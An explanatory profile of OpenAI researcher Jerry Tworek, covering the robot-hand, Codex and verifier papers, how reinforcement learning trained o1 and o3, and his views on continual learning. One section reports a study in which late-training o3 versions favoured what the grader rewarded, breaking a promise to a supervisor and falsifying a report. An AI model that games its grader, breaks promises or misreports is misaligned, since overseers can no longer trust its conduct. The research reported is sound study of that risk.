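# Jerry Tworek: reinforcement learning at OpenAI, the o1 model and the departure

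## Tworek's early work at OpenAI on robot control and code models

Jerry Tworek is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2019 to January 2026. He led the research behind o1, the company's first reasoning model (a language model that learns through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers). He studied applied mathematics at the University of Warsaw and received a master's degree there in 2013, according to The Org's career profile, *Jerry Tworek*. He then worked in quantitative finance, with a period as a graphics engineer in between. At OpenAI he started as a research scientist, became a research lead and finished as vice president of research. Press accounts differ on when he became vice president. Business Today's *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* gives 2022, while *OpenAI's Top Reasoning Expert Departs After Building o3,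 o1, GPT-4, and Codex* gives 2025. The later date seems more likely because his personal page, *Jerry Tworek's Homepage*, as reproduced on a mirror site, still uses the title "research lead" above a list of work running to August 2025. He announced his resignation on 5 January 2026, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026).

Almost all current large language models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and its design lets each word in a text draw on information from the words before it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text. Each wrong prediction leads to a small change in the parameters. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right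 answers. The model learns what text usually looks like this way, so it may write a program that looks right but doesn't run.

In reinforcement learning, a model instead tries actions, receives a score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Somebody has to decide how to compute that score, called the reward. This is difficult for a poem, but a computer can score some tasks without human help, and most of what Tworek worked on before o1 was of that kind.

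### The robot hand

The first such task was a Rubik's Cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) taught a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate the puzzle. Existing software, the Kociemba solver, supplied the sequence of moves, so the researchers only had to train the hand to turn the top face by 90 degrees and to flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top, without dropping it.

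All the training took place in simulation, since reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a physical hand could withstand. The project accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. The policy, the network that chooses the finger movements, earned 5 points for each completed turn or flip, lost 20 for dropping the cube, and received smaller rewards for getting closer to the goal.

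The trouble with simulators is that they are always somewhat wrong. Researchers already had a partial remedy called domain randomization, in which they vary friction, gravity, object size and so on during training, so that the policy cannot depend on any one version of the physics. But they had to choose the ranges by hand. The new method, automatic domain randomization, chose them as training went along:

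1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, with settings that the team measured on the real robot.
2. Each varied quantity gets a lower and an upper bound, and the program draws its value at random between them.
3. Now and then the program fixes one quantity at one of its bounds, draws the rest as usual, and records how the policy performs.
4. Once it has enough results it averages them. A good average moves that bound outwards by a fixed step; a poor one pulls it back in.

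The range of simulated conditions therefore widens only as fast as the policy learns to handle it. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8) and the cube's edge from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

Akkaya and colleagues then tested the policies on the real hand. A second network, also trained only on computer-rendered images, estimated the cube's position from three cameras, while a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. Each policy got ten trials on one randomly chosen scramble of 26 face turns. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up.

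| Policy | How it sensed the face angles | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, about two weeks of training | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months of training | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months of training, widest ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
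| Same policy as the row above | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate represents two successes in ten trials. The scramble was about as hard as possible, and nearly every cube needs fewer turns, so the rate somewhat understates the hand's ability. However, no policy in the table handled an ordinary cube. The better results relied on custom electronics inside it, and even for the camera-only runs the team cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the vision network could detect which way a face had turned.

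The policy also adjusted to the particular cube it was holding, even though its parameters stayed fixed. In simulated trials, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. When the researchers wiped its short-term memory partway through, it slowed down again before recovering.

The paper lists its eighteen authors alphabetically but ends with a statement of who did what. Andrychowicz, Plappert and Ribas developed the first version of automatic domain randomization. Tworek, Litwin and Zhang improved it for reinforcement learning. Tworek also worked with six others on the training setup and developed the simulated cube alone. The simulated cube has 26 rigid pieces and 66 degrees of freedom. With perfectly sharp-edged pieces, the faces tolerated too little misalignment, so the final version has bevelled edges. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team. On the homepage,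 Tworek claims "one of core breakthroughs" in the project without naming it. It could be the simulated cube or the improved randomization.

### Codex and the value of many attempts

OpenAI dissolved the robotics team in 2020, and Zaremba went on to lead teams working on language and code models, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Wojciech Zaremba*. Tworek also moved to code. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, could already write simple Python programs although nobody had trained it specifically for that. The obvious next question was how well a model could program if it were trained to.

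*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex. The researchers fine-tuned GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters, continuing their training on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The models were still trained to predict the next token. To the researchers' surprise, starting from a model already trained on English gave no better final result than training from scratch, though it reached that result faster.

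The test is probably the more lasting part of the paper. Earlier work often scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, which makes little sense because two programs can look alike and behave differently. Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 problems in their HumanEval set by hand, because GitHub, and hence the training data, already held solutions to many public exercises. Each problem describes a function and comes with an average of 7.7 unit tests, which automatically run the function and check its output. The researchers ran the generated programs in a sealed-off environment in case any of them did damage.

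A model that samples its output at random will give different programs on different tries, so the score depends on how many tries it gets. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for a problem, generate n programs, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of k programs contains only failures. Suppose a model writes 10 programs, 2 of them pass, and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five programs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of those use failures alone. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A tempting shortcut takes the 20% success rate and computes 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues reject that shortcut as biased. They used 200 samples per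 problem and averaged the results over the whole set.

With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 70.2%. Codex-S, a version trained further on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100.

These second figures assume that someone has the tests and can use them to pick out a program that works. When the researchers instead chose the program out of 100 to which Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%. The 33-point gap is a fair measure of how much a reliable checker would have helped, since Codex-S could often produce a correct program but its probabilities did not reliably identify which one it was.

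Codex's pass rate also fell by a factor of two to three with each additional step when a description chained together simple string operations. When the existing code contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when instructed to write correct code. This would be expected from a system that learns to continue text with more of the same kind.

These scores are all out of date. Less than two years later, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval in a single attempt, and models have long since surpassed that figure too.

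The author list suggests that Tworek had a large role in the paper. Tworek is second of the 58 people listed, one of six marked as equal contributors and one of four with a contact address. This fits the claim on Tworek's homepage to have been "one of the primary contributors" to the paper. Tworek also claims there to have started OpenAI's research into training language models on code.

### Copilot, plugins and GPT-4

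There is less evidence about Tworek's work on the products. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type, came out in June 2021. Tworek claims to have carried out every stage of the research and trained the model behind it, but only Tworek's own account supports this. Chen and colleagues add only that Copilot ran on "a distinct production version" of Codex, so the published scores do not describe the product. The claim also does not make Tworek head of the effort, since the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Wojciech Zaremba* introduces Zaremba as head of the teams working on Copilot and Codex.

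Code models used in an editor must also fill gaps in existing code, where there is text on both sides. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) got ordinary left-to-right models to do this by moving a passage from the middle of a training document to the end. The model then learns to produce the missing part after seeing the text around it, with no loss in its normal abilities. Tworek is sixth of seven authors, and on his homepage he claims only to have "supervised and advised" the work, which is some reason to take his larger claims there seriously.

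Tworek also says the team's research on conversational agents that write code made ChatGPT useful to programmers, and claims to have led the research on plugins. OpenAI released plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services, in March 2023. The same work covered the code interpreter, which let the model run the programs it wrote.

The detailed credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) list Tworek as "Code lead" in the reinforcement learning and alignment group, and among the contributors to code capability and to optimization and architecture. This was a senior role in one part of a very large project. John Schulman was overall lead for reinforcement learning and alignment, and Jakub Pachocki was overall lead for pretraining. Some press accounts of Tworek's role are wrong. *OpenAI's Top Reasoning Expert Departs After Building o3, o1, GPT-4, and Codex*, an article on the resignation,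 calls Tworek "Chief Researcher for GPT-4", a title that doesn't appear in the credits, and Business Today describes Tworek as managing GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* is closer to the record in calling Tworek a "key player".

The homepage also credits the team's research with making GPT-4 the strongest model in the world at programming challenges. This was defensible, though GPT-4 only narrowly beat the previous best model score of 65.8% on HumanEval. It did poorly against people, however. OpenAI estimated its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, at 392, which put it in the bottom 5% of contestants.

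### Checkable answers as a training signal

GPT-4's reinforcement learning drew its reward largely from human judgements of which response was better. Tworek's code work pointed to another source, unit tests, and their use in training began with Codex-S. For its training set, Chen and colleagues gathered 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview sites and about 40,000 more from open-source projects. Many were ambiguous or broken, so they used the unit tests to choose which problems to keep. They had Codex write 100 solutions to each problem and discarded every problem for which none passed.

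*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to arithmetic. Tworek is eighth of its twelve authors, and the homepage says some ideas from teaching models to program also worked for mathematics. The team commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps each. Large models did surprisingly poorly on them, because an early mistake spoils the rest of the solution.

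To address this, the researchers added a second model, the verifier. They first fine-tuned a model briefly on worked solutions and had it generate 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone and trained the verifier to predict that mark. For each new problem, the first model again generated 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With the verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion, which was about 30 times larger.

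Two smaller findings in the paper look more important now than they did then. When the researchers made the 6-billion-parameter model answer with no intermediate steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%, so much of its accuracy depended on writing out the steps. Generating more solutions per problem helped only up to about 400, after which performance began to drop. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to the search turning up wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rated highly. The verifier's training labels were also imperfect, since a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning.

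The 2021 scores are now as outdated as Codex's. Cobbe and colleagues estimated by naive extrapolation that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. In 2023, *TinyGSM* reported 81.5% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with the help of a verifier and a large set of machine-written exercises.

Both 2021 papers used ordinary supervised training. The automatic check filtered problems in one and labelled examples for a second model in the other, but it did not serve as a reward in either. Even so, the papers had nearly all the ingredients of reinforcement learning: a model that makes many attempts, some of them right, and a program that identifies the right ones. Tworek seems to have already had in mind combining language models with reinforcement learning. 许's *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, a Chinese account of an interview with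 Tworek after the departure, describes the first Codex as the product of an experiment in combining the two, which the team could not scale up for a long time.

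## How reinforcement learning trained o1 and o3, and what Tworek's part was

Tworek traces o1 to a plan older than GPT-3. According to 许's account of the interview, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a route to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) at a company meeting in early 2019. OpenAI would train a huge generative model on all the data it could get, then train the model further with reinforcement learning. When GPT-3 went into training, Tworek's first thought was how to do reinforcement learning with it.

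The plan doesn't specify what the model should practise on or what should earn a reward. It is general enough that GPT-4, which was pretrained on text and then trained with reinforcement learning based largely on human ratings, fits it about as well as o1 does. For years the attempts brought only small gains. According to Tworek, the data, the algorithms and the experimental set-ups all held the team back. The team also faced a circular problem common in AI labs, where a project needs results to get scarce chips but needs chips to get results. Then one experiment gave a faint sign that the approach might work. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, offered Tworek GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, and asked whether the team could scale the result up. The team eventually increased the amount of reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude.

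The project was first called Q*, then Strawberry and finally o1, according to Core Memory. Three other members of the team give a similar account in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman says the name "Strawberry" was chosen because someone in the room was eating a box of strawberries. Brown recalls years of research, much of which failed, and says leadership kept funding it.

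For these three, though, the turning point was reading the model's output. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to improve models at mathematics, and had helped build several special-purpose systems. A model trained with the new method outscored all of them. It also wrote that it had made a mistake, then went back and tried another way. Lightman had not expected this from a system that only predicts the next token. The team had long discussed how to build in this "backtracking", but according to Brown, it appeared almost by itself once they tried the simple baseline of letting the model work for longer. This is compatible with Tworek's emphasis on GPUs, since longer attempts use more computation, but all these accounts come from inside the team.

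### The training loop

The general method starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, each time writing a chain of thought (the intermediate text it produces while working towards an answer) and then an answer. The program scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. The process then repeats with other problems.

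Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus this mean:

- correct attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- wrong attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The algorithm then moves the parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(attemptᵢ | problem)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, p is the probability that the model gives to the attempt's entire text, and ∇ (the gradient) is the change in parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The two correct attempts each get an upward push of weight 0.75 and the six wrong ones a downward push of weight 0.25.

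Subtracting the mean makes the size of the push depend on how hard the problem is for the model. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +0.875, but if seven succeed, each gets only +0.125. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which may be one reason the early attempts achieved so little.

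The score also applies to the whole attempt, so a lucky guess gets the full +0.75, and so does a chain of thought in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. Over many problems, rewarding these corrections can make backtracking common without anyone having written an example of it.

OpenAI has not published the algorithm behind o1, so this example shows only the general method. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published an algorithm called GRPO, which compares attempts within a group much as in this example. Tworek discussed GRPO in The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025). OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes the o1 algorithm only as large-scale and highly data-efficient. It also says that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. OpenAI later disclosed that o1 had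 also learned to write and run code, so it could test a program before submitting it.

*o1 a technical primer*, written by outsiders, concludes that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm and that the search happens inside the chain of thought. Brown draws the same contrast between o1 and AlphaGo, the Go program, which spent about 30 seconds on a move. AlphaGo's search method worked for Go but would not have worked for poker, whereas a chain of thought can be about anything that people can put into words.

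OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and being able to monitor the text for signs of problems such as manipulation. OpenAI argued that monitoring would work only if it did not train the model to make its chain of thought conform to company policy or user preferences. The raw text might therefore contain things that OpenAI did not want users to see.

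### What o1 could do in September 2024

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and compared it with GPT-4o, its main model at the time. Users got only an early version, o1-preview, that day, so they could not yet try the model in the last column below. The percentages are for one attempt per question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths for US high school students) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
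| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult physics, chemistry and biology) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

Eighteen months earlier, GPT-4 had been in the bottom 5% on Codeforces. On GPQA Diamond, o1 beat experts with PhDs recruited by OpenAI to take the test, though OpenAI cautioned that this did not make it more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

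The gains were uneven. On GPQA Diamond, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but by fewer than 8 in biology. When human raters compared anonymous answers to open-ended questions, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. Brown's explanation is that extra work helps most where a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognize, as in a Sudoku puzzle. Thinking longer doesn't help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan. Problems with easily recognized answers also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answers and assign the reward.

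Brown thought two graphs in the announcement mattered more than the scores. One shows accuracy on AIME rising with the amount of reinforcement learning. The other shows it rising with test-time compute, the computation a model uses on a question after training, for instance by writing a longer chain of thought. Both plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the one before. Brown concedes that the returns diminish. But AI companies had mostly improved their models with ever larger pretraining runs, and there were worries that this was becoming too expensive. OpenAI now had two more ways to get better answers by using more computation, and it had hardly begun to use either.

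A model can also use test-time compute to make more attempts at a problem, as Codex did. Taking the most common answer out of 64 raised o1's AIME score to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function, much like the 2021 verifier, raised it to 93%.

### o3 and the programming contests

OpenAI also had to decide how much human engineering to put around such a model. It compared two approaches in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, researchers gave o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and then built an elaborate contest strategy around the result, o1-ioi:

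1. They split each problem into its separately scored subtasks and had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model also wrote test inputs. Programs that produced identical outputs on all of these went into one group.
3. A formula ranked the programs and groups, using a learned scoring function and the results on available tests. The researchers had tuned its weights on earlier years' contests.
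4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants, and started with the hardest subtasks.

The other approach was more training. o3, the successor to o1, had no contest-specific strategy of this kind. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that o3 had used the most computation to write.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score (out of 600) |
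|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1,807 | 156 (50 programs chosen at random) |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3, early versions | 2,724 | 395.64 |

The gold medal line was about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362 without any strategy, so it could write good programs but could not reliably pick them out. Codex had earlier had the same weakness, and o3 had partly learned to deal with it. For problems where checking was difficult, o3 often used a method that nobody had designed for it. It wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then compared the two programs' outputs on small cases.

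The comparison is good evidence for scaling, though not a controlled experiment. o3 had far more training compute and newer training data than o1-ioi, and it was tested on the 2024 contest after it had taken place. OpenAI did not report how o3 would have scored with the hand-built strategy. People also chose the rule for o3's submissions, which was to submit the 50 programs that took the most computation to produce. Outside contests, an early version of o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

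When it released o3 on 16 April 2025, OpenAI said it had spent ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning as before, with a similar increase in test-time compute, and still saw clear gains. Reinforcement learning had also taught o3 when to search the web, run Python code or manipulate an image in the middle of its chain of thought. Tworek described the sequence to the MAD Podcast in similar terms: o1 was a technology demonstration that was good at puzzles, and the change with o3 was tool use. (He later found that scaling reinforcement learning was less powerful than he had believed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*.)

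These scores are now out of date. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) presents a system that surpasses the highest human score at the IOI. It relies on reinforcement learning with rewards from running the code, but also on a procedure called GenCorrect, which repeatedly refines solutions at test time. Strategies outside the model itself were therefore still in use after o3.

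### A side effect of o3's training

Training that rewards only the outcome doesn't distinguish between a model's reasons for producing it. A model may do a task well because that is what its users want, or because it has learned to predict what the grader (the program or model that computes the reward) will score highly. Both cases look the same as long as the grader rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, took four versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They fine-tuned copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second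 copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when users prefer it

If one copy uses the style 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that gives both parties equal weight should have a gap near zero.

The full experiment used three neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described the wishes of the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and the requirements of a fictional EU law. There were 36 fine-tuned copies of each version of o3, covering every pair of these four parties in both directions for each style choice. The average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late versions, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

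In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and was then given a programming task that required that tool. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while others had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
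|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the figure does not mean that they taught o3 to lie. How much the model's honesty depended on the grader did change during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave the same pattern.

The method seems to work, since deliberately training a separate open model to cheat on unit tests raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points. But the evidence about o3 comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short, simple tasks, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was smaller and less certain. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have changed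 the models in ways they did not check. None of the versions had received safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used. The result is best read as a fairly strong warning about the training loop, because the trend was specific to the grader.

### The Codex agent, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI built several products on o3 within four months of its release. In May 2025 it reused the name Codex for an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. Tworek says his team trained the new Codex on top of o3. The agent works in the cloud on many tasks in parallel and submits finished changes to a code repository. ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer and web browser, followed in July and used the same technology.

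GPT-5 came out in August. On his homepage, Tworek describes its reasoning model as "heavily based on o3", and on the MAD Podcast he called it roughly "o3.1". Mark Chen, another of o1's leaders, gave pretraining more of the credit in Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5*. He described GPT-4 as the culmination of scaled pretraining, and GPT-5 as a combination of that pretraining with the o-series' reasoning. Their accounts differ mainly because Tworek was talking about the reasoning model and Chen about GPT-5 as a whole. OpenAI had said at o3's launch that it meant to merge its two lines of models.

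### Who did what

OpenAI's contributions page for o1 lists seven leaders of the reasoning research: Pachocki, Tworek, Liam Fedus, Lukasz Kaiser, Mark Chen, Szymon Sidor and Wojciech Zaremba. Of the seven, only Tworek is marked "overall". The page doesn't define the word, but it most naturally means that Tworek led the research as a whole, as the homepage also claims. The Decoder likewise reports that Tworek ran the "Reasoning Models" team.

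That is a large share of the credit for o1, but it is for leading a large group. The page names 21 foundational contributors, including Sutskever, Brown, Lightman, and Ilge Akkaya and Karl Cobbe, who are listed first on the robot-hand and verifier papers. It names another 47 people as core contributors, followed by a longer list. The competitive programming paper also lists Tworek under leadership, and credits Ahmed El-Kishky and Mostafa Rohaninejad with training the IOI model.

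The ideas are harder to attribute. Tworek credits Sutskever with the plan and Pachocki with the decisive computing power. Lightman recalls that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that it improved whenever they did. In *WhynotTV EP4 transcript* (liyuan24, 2026), Jiayi Weng, one of the listed contributors, claims to have built the software that OpenAI's post-training reinforcement learning runs on. Tworek is not credited with a particular algorithm in any of these accounts.

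Less is on record about Tworek's part in o3 than in o1. OpenAI's launch page lists him among the model's contributors, but the list is alphabetical and doesn't give roles. The Transcript Desk, in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, credits the post-training team that Dubois co-leads with helping to build both o3 and GPT-5's reasoning model.

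## Tworek's views on reinforcement learning, continual learning and AGI

After GPT-3 and GPT-4, Tworek thought reinforcement learning was the last missing piece for AGI, and that pushing it far enough would probably solve the remaining problems. In 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. This account comes from 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on a conversation between Tworek and Rohan Anil, a former pretraining lead on Google's Gemini models. By the time of that conversation, published in August 2026, Tworek had concluded that the models lacked something more basic. He calls it continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from new experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities.

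### How the forecast changed

Tworek was already more guarded in public before he left OpenAI. Kowalski's *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism* summarizes the MAD Podcast interview of October 2025, in which he rejected the idea that reinforcement learning alone leads to AGI. He said that reinforcement learning and pretraining need each other, and he expected future systems to add further elements. The plan had always been to apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, so this was a smaller change of view than it may seem. He also thought that OpenAI was on the right track and that progress would come from adding components to the existing architecture (the basic design of the network) rather than replacing it.

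Three months later he wanted new architectures. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek: Why One of OpenAI's Top Researchers Walked Away* (2026), an online summary of the Core Memory interview, reports that a year and a half earlier he had been certain that maximal reinforcement learning would amount to AGI. His definition of AGI now required at least continual learning and multimodal perception, the ability to take in inputs such as images and sound as well as text. He estimated that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2029.

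That range may be unreliable. The summary puts his earlier expectation at 2026, a year later than 机器之心 does, and neither account dates from 2024. The summary also attributes to Ilya Sutskever the view that the age of research is ending, whereas he argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that AI is moving from an age of scaling into an age of research. Still, both accounts agree that Tworek pushed his date back, though only by a few years.

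On the Unsupervised Learning podcast a week later, he described AGI differently. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," he said of current models, as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He would not use the term AGI until models could work through difficulties and "get unstuck on solving a problem". This definition requires persistence, while the one from the week before lists abilities, so a system could meet only one of them. It is unclear which definition the 2024 forecast used, so it's hard to say how wrong it was. Tworek told the MAD Podcast that someone from ten years ago might call today's ChatGPT AGI.

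According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), he also expected robotics to have a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT in two to three years, and biology in perhaps three to four.

### Why the laboratory does the learning

Tworek's argument for continual learning starts with how laboratories measure progress. Researchers decide what a model should be good at, build training tasks for it, and test it on similar tasks. He describes the training tasks and the tests as two sides of one coin. Scores naturally rise if a laboratory keeps training. His own team at OpenAI, for example, trained o1-ioi on hard programming problems and then entered it in a programming contest. The score did measure something, because the contest problems were new, but they were similar in kind to the ones used in training.

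By the summer of 2026, Tworek was saying that "the era of evals" (standardized tests of a model) "is done", according to AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation, Auto-research is moving from benchmarks*. He increasingly sees the real test as whether a system keeps improving in live use.

Real work is harder to prepare for because users ask for vague things, their tools change, and tasks combine in ways that no training set covered. According to Stellar Moments, Tworek sees practically no limit to how good a model can get at what it trains on, but doubts that the skill carries over well to other things. Some feedback is also slow. It may take years to see how well a book does in the market, and a founder may wait five or ten years to find out whether an early decision was good or just lucky.

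In Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), Ashvin Nair also says that reinforcement learning doesn't generalize beyond the kinds of problem it trains on. Nair worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI and now leads model development at the coding company Cursor. His support for Tworek's view is well informed but hardly independent, since both men are drawing on the same models.

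When a deployed model fails at something, the user can paste in the error message or rephrase the request. But the model's parameters stay fixed, so the failure changes nothing for the next user. People at the laboratory have to collect such failures, add training data and release a new version. Tworek concludes that the laboratory is doing the learning. He accepts that this loop is powerful and makes each release better than the last, but objects that it is slow and needs a great deal of data.

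### Remembering without learning

In-context learning is one of two existing ways for a deployed model to take in something new. The model uses information in the current prompt or conversation without changing its parameters. Tworek grants that this is flexible and mostly avoids damaging what the model already knows, but he objects that the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, is limited. When a coding session gets too long, the tool has to compress the history and loses detail, and a new session starts with none of that history. He argues that a model that remembers only the last few tens of minutes hasn't really learned anything for the long term. The robot hand from 2019 had the same weakness, since it lost its adjustment to a particular cube when the researchers wiped its short-term memory.

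Companies partly work around this by having the model keep notes that it can look up in later sessions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, argues that notes cannot solve the problem. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned and hands the notes to another beginner, who does the same. No matter how many students repeat this, he argues, the notes will never let the next one play well at the first attempt. The example favors his argument, because physical skills are unusually hard to write down and these students start with no skill at all. A deployed model already knows how to program, and the information it lacks may fit in a note, such as a list of the tests a company runs before a release.

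The other way is fine-tuning, whose effects last because it changes the parameters. Its main problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when its parameters are updated on new data. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, can show the cause. It takes two numbers, x and y, and computes ax + by.

1. The model has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), with a = 1 and b = 1.
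2. Its new task is to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Only a affects this answer, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1.
3. The new answer is now correct, but for the old input the model gives 3 + 1 = 4.

The values a = 3 and b = −1 would have given both right answers. But the new example doesn't push b towards −1, so training would have to include the old example again. In a large network, many abilities share the same parameters, and the same thing happens on a much bigger scale.

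Laboratories therefore mix old data in with the new. Another workaround is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes (the publication only shares its name with the network design). LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. If one layer of a network is a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted layer is

W + BA

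where B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows. W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 65,500. This is cheap and leaves W intact, but so small a correction has little room for a large new skill.

Tworek also objects that fine-tuning usually needs a lot of data and computation, while a person can adjust after a few examples. He calls training a "fundamentally fragile process" that researchers have to keep on course, whereas human learning tends to stabilize itself. This fragility matters because a system that learns in deployment would have to train without a team of engineers watching each run.

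### A network with its own way of learning

Tworek's proposed third way is meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The architecture itself would contain a procedure for determining what to keep from new experience, how to connect it with existing knowledge and when to change the system's behaviour. The procedure would need little data and would not erase earlier abilities. His description gives requirements more than a design.

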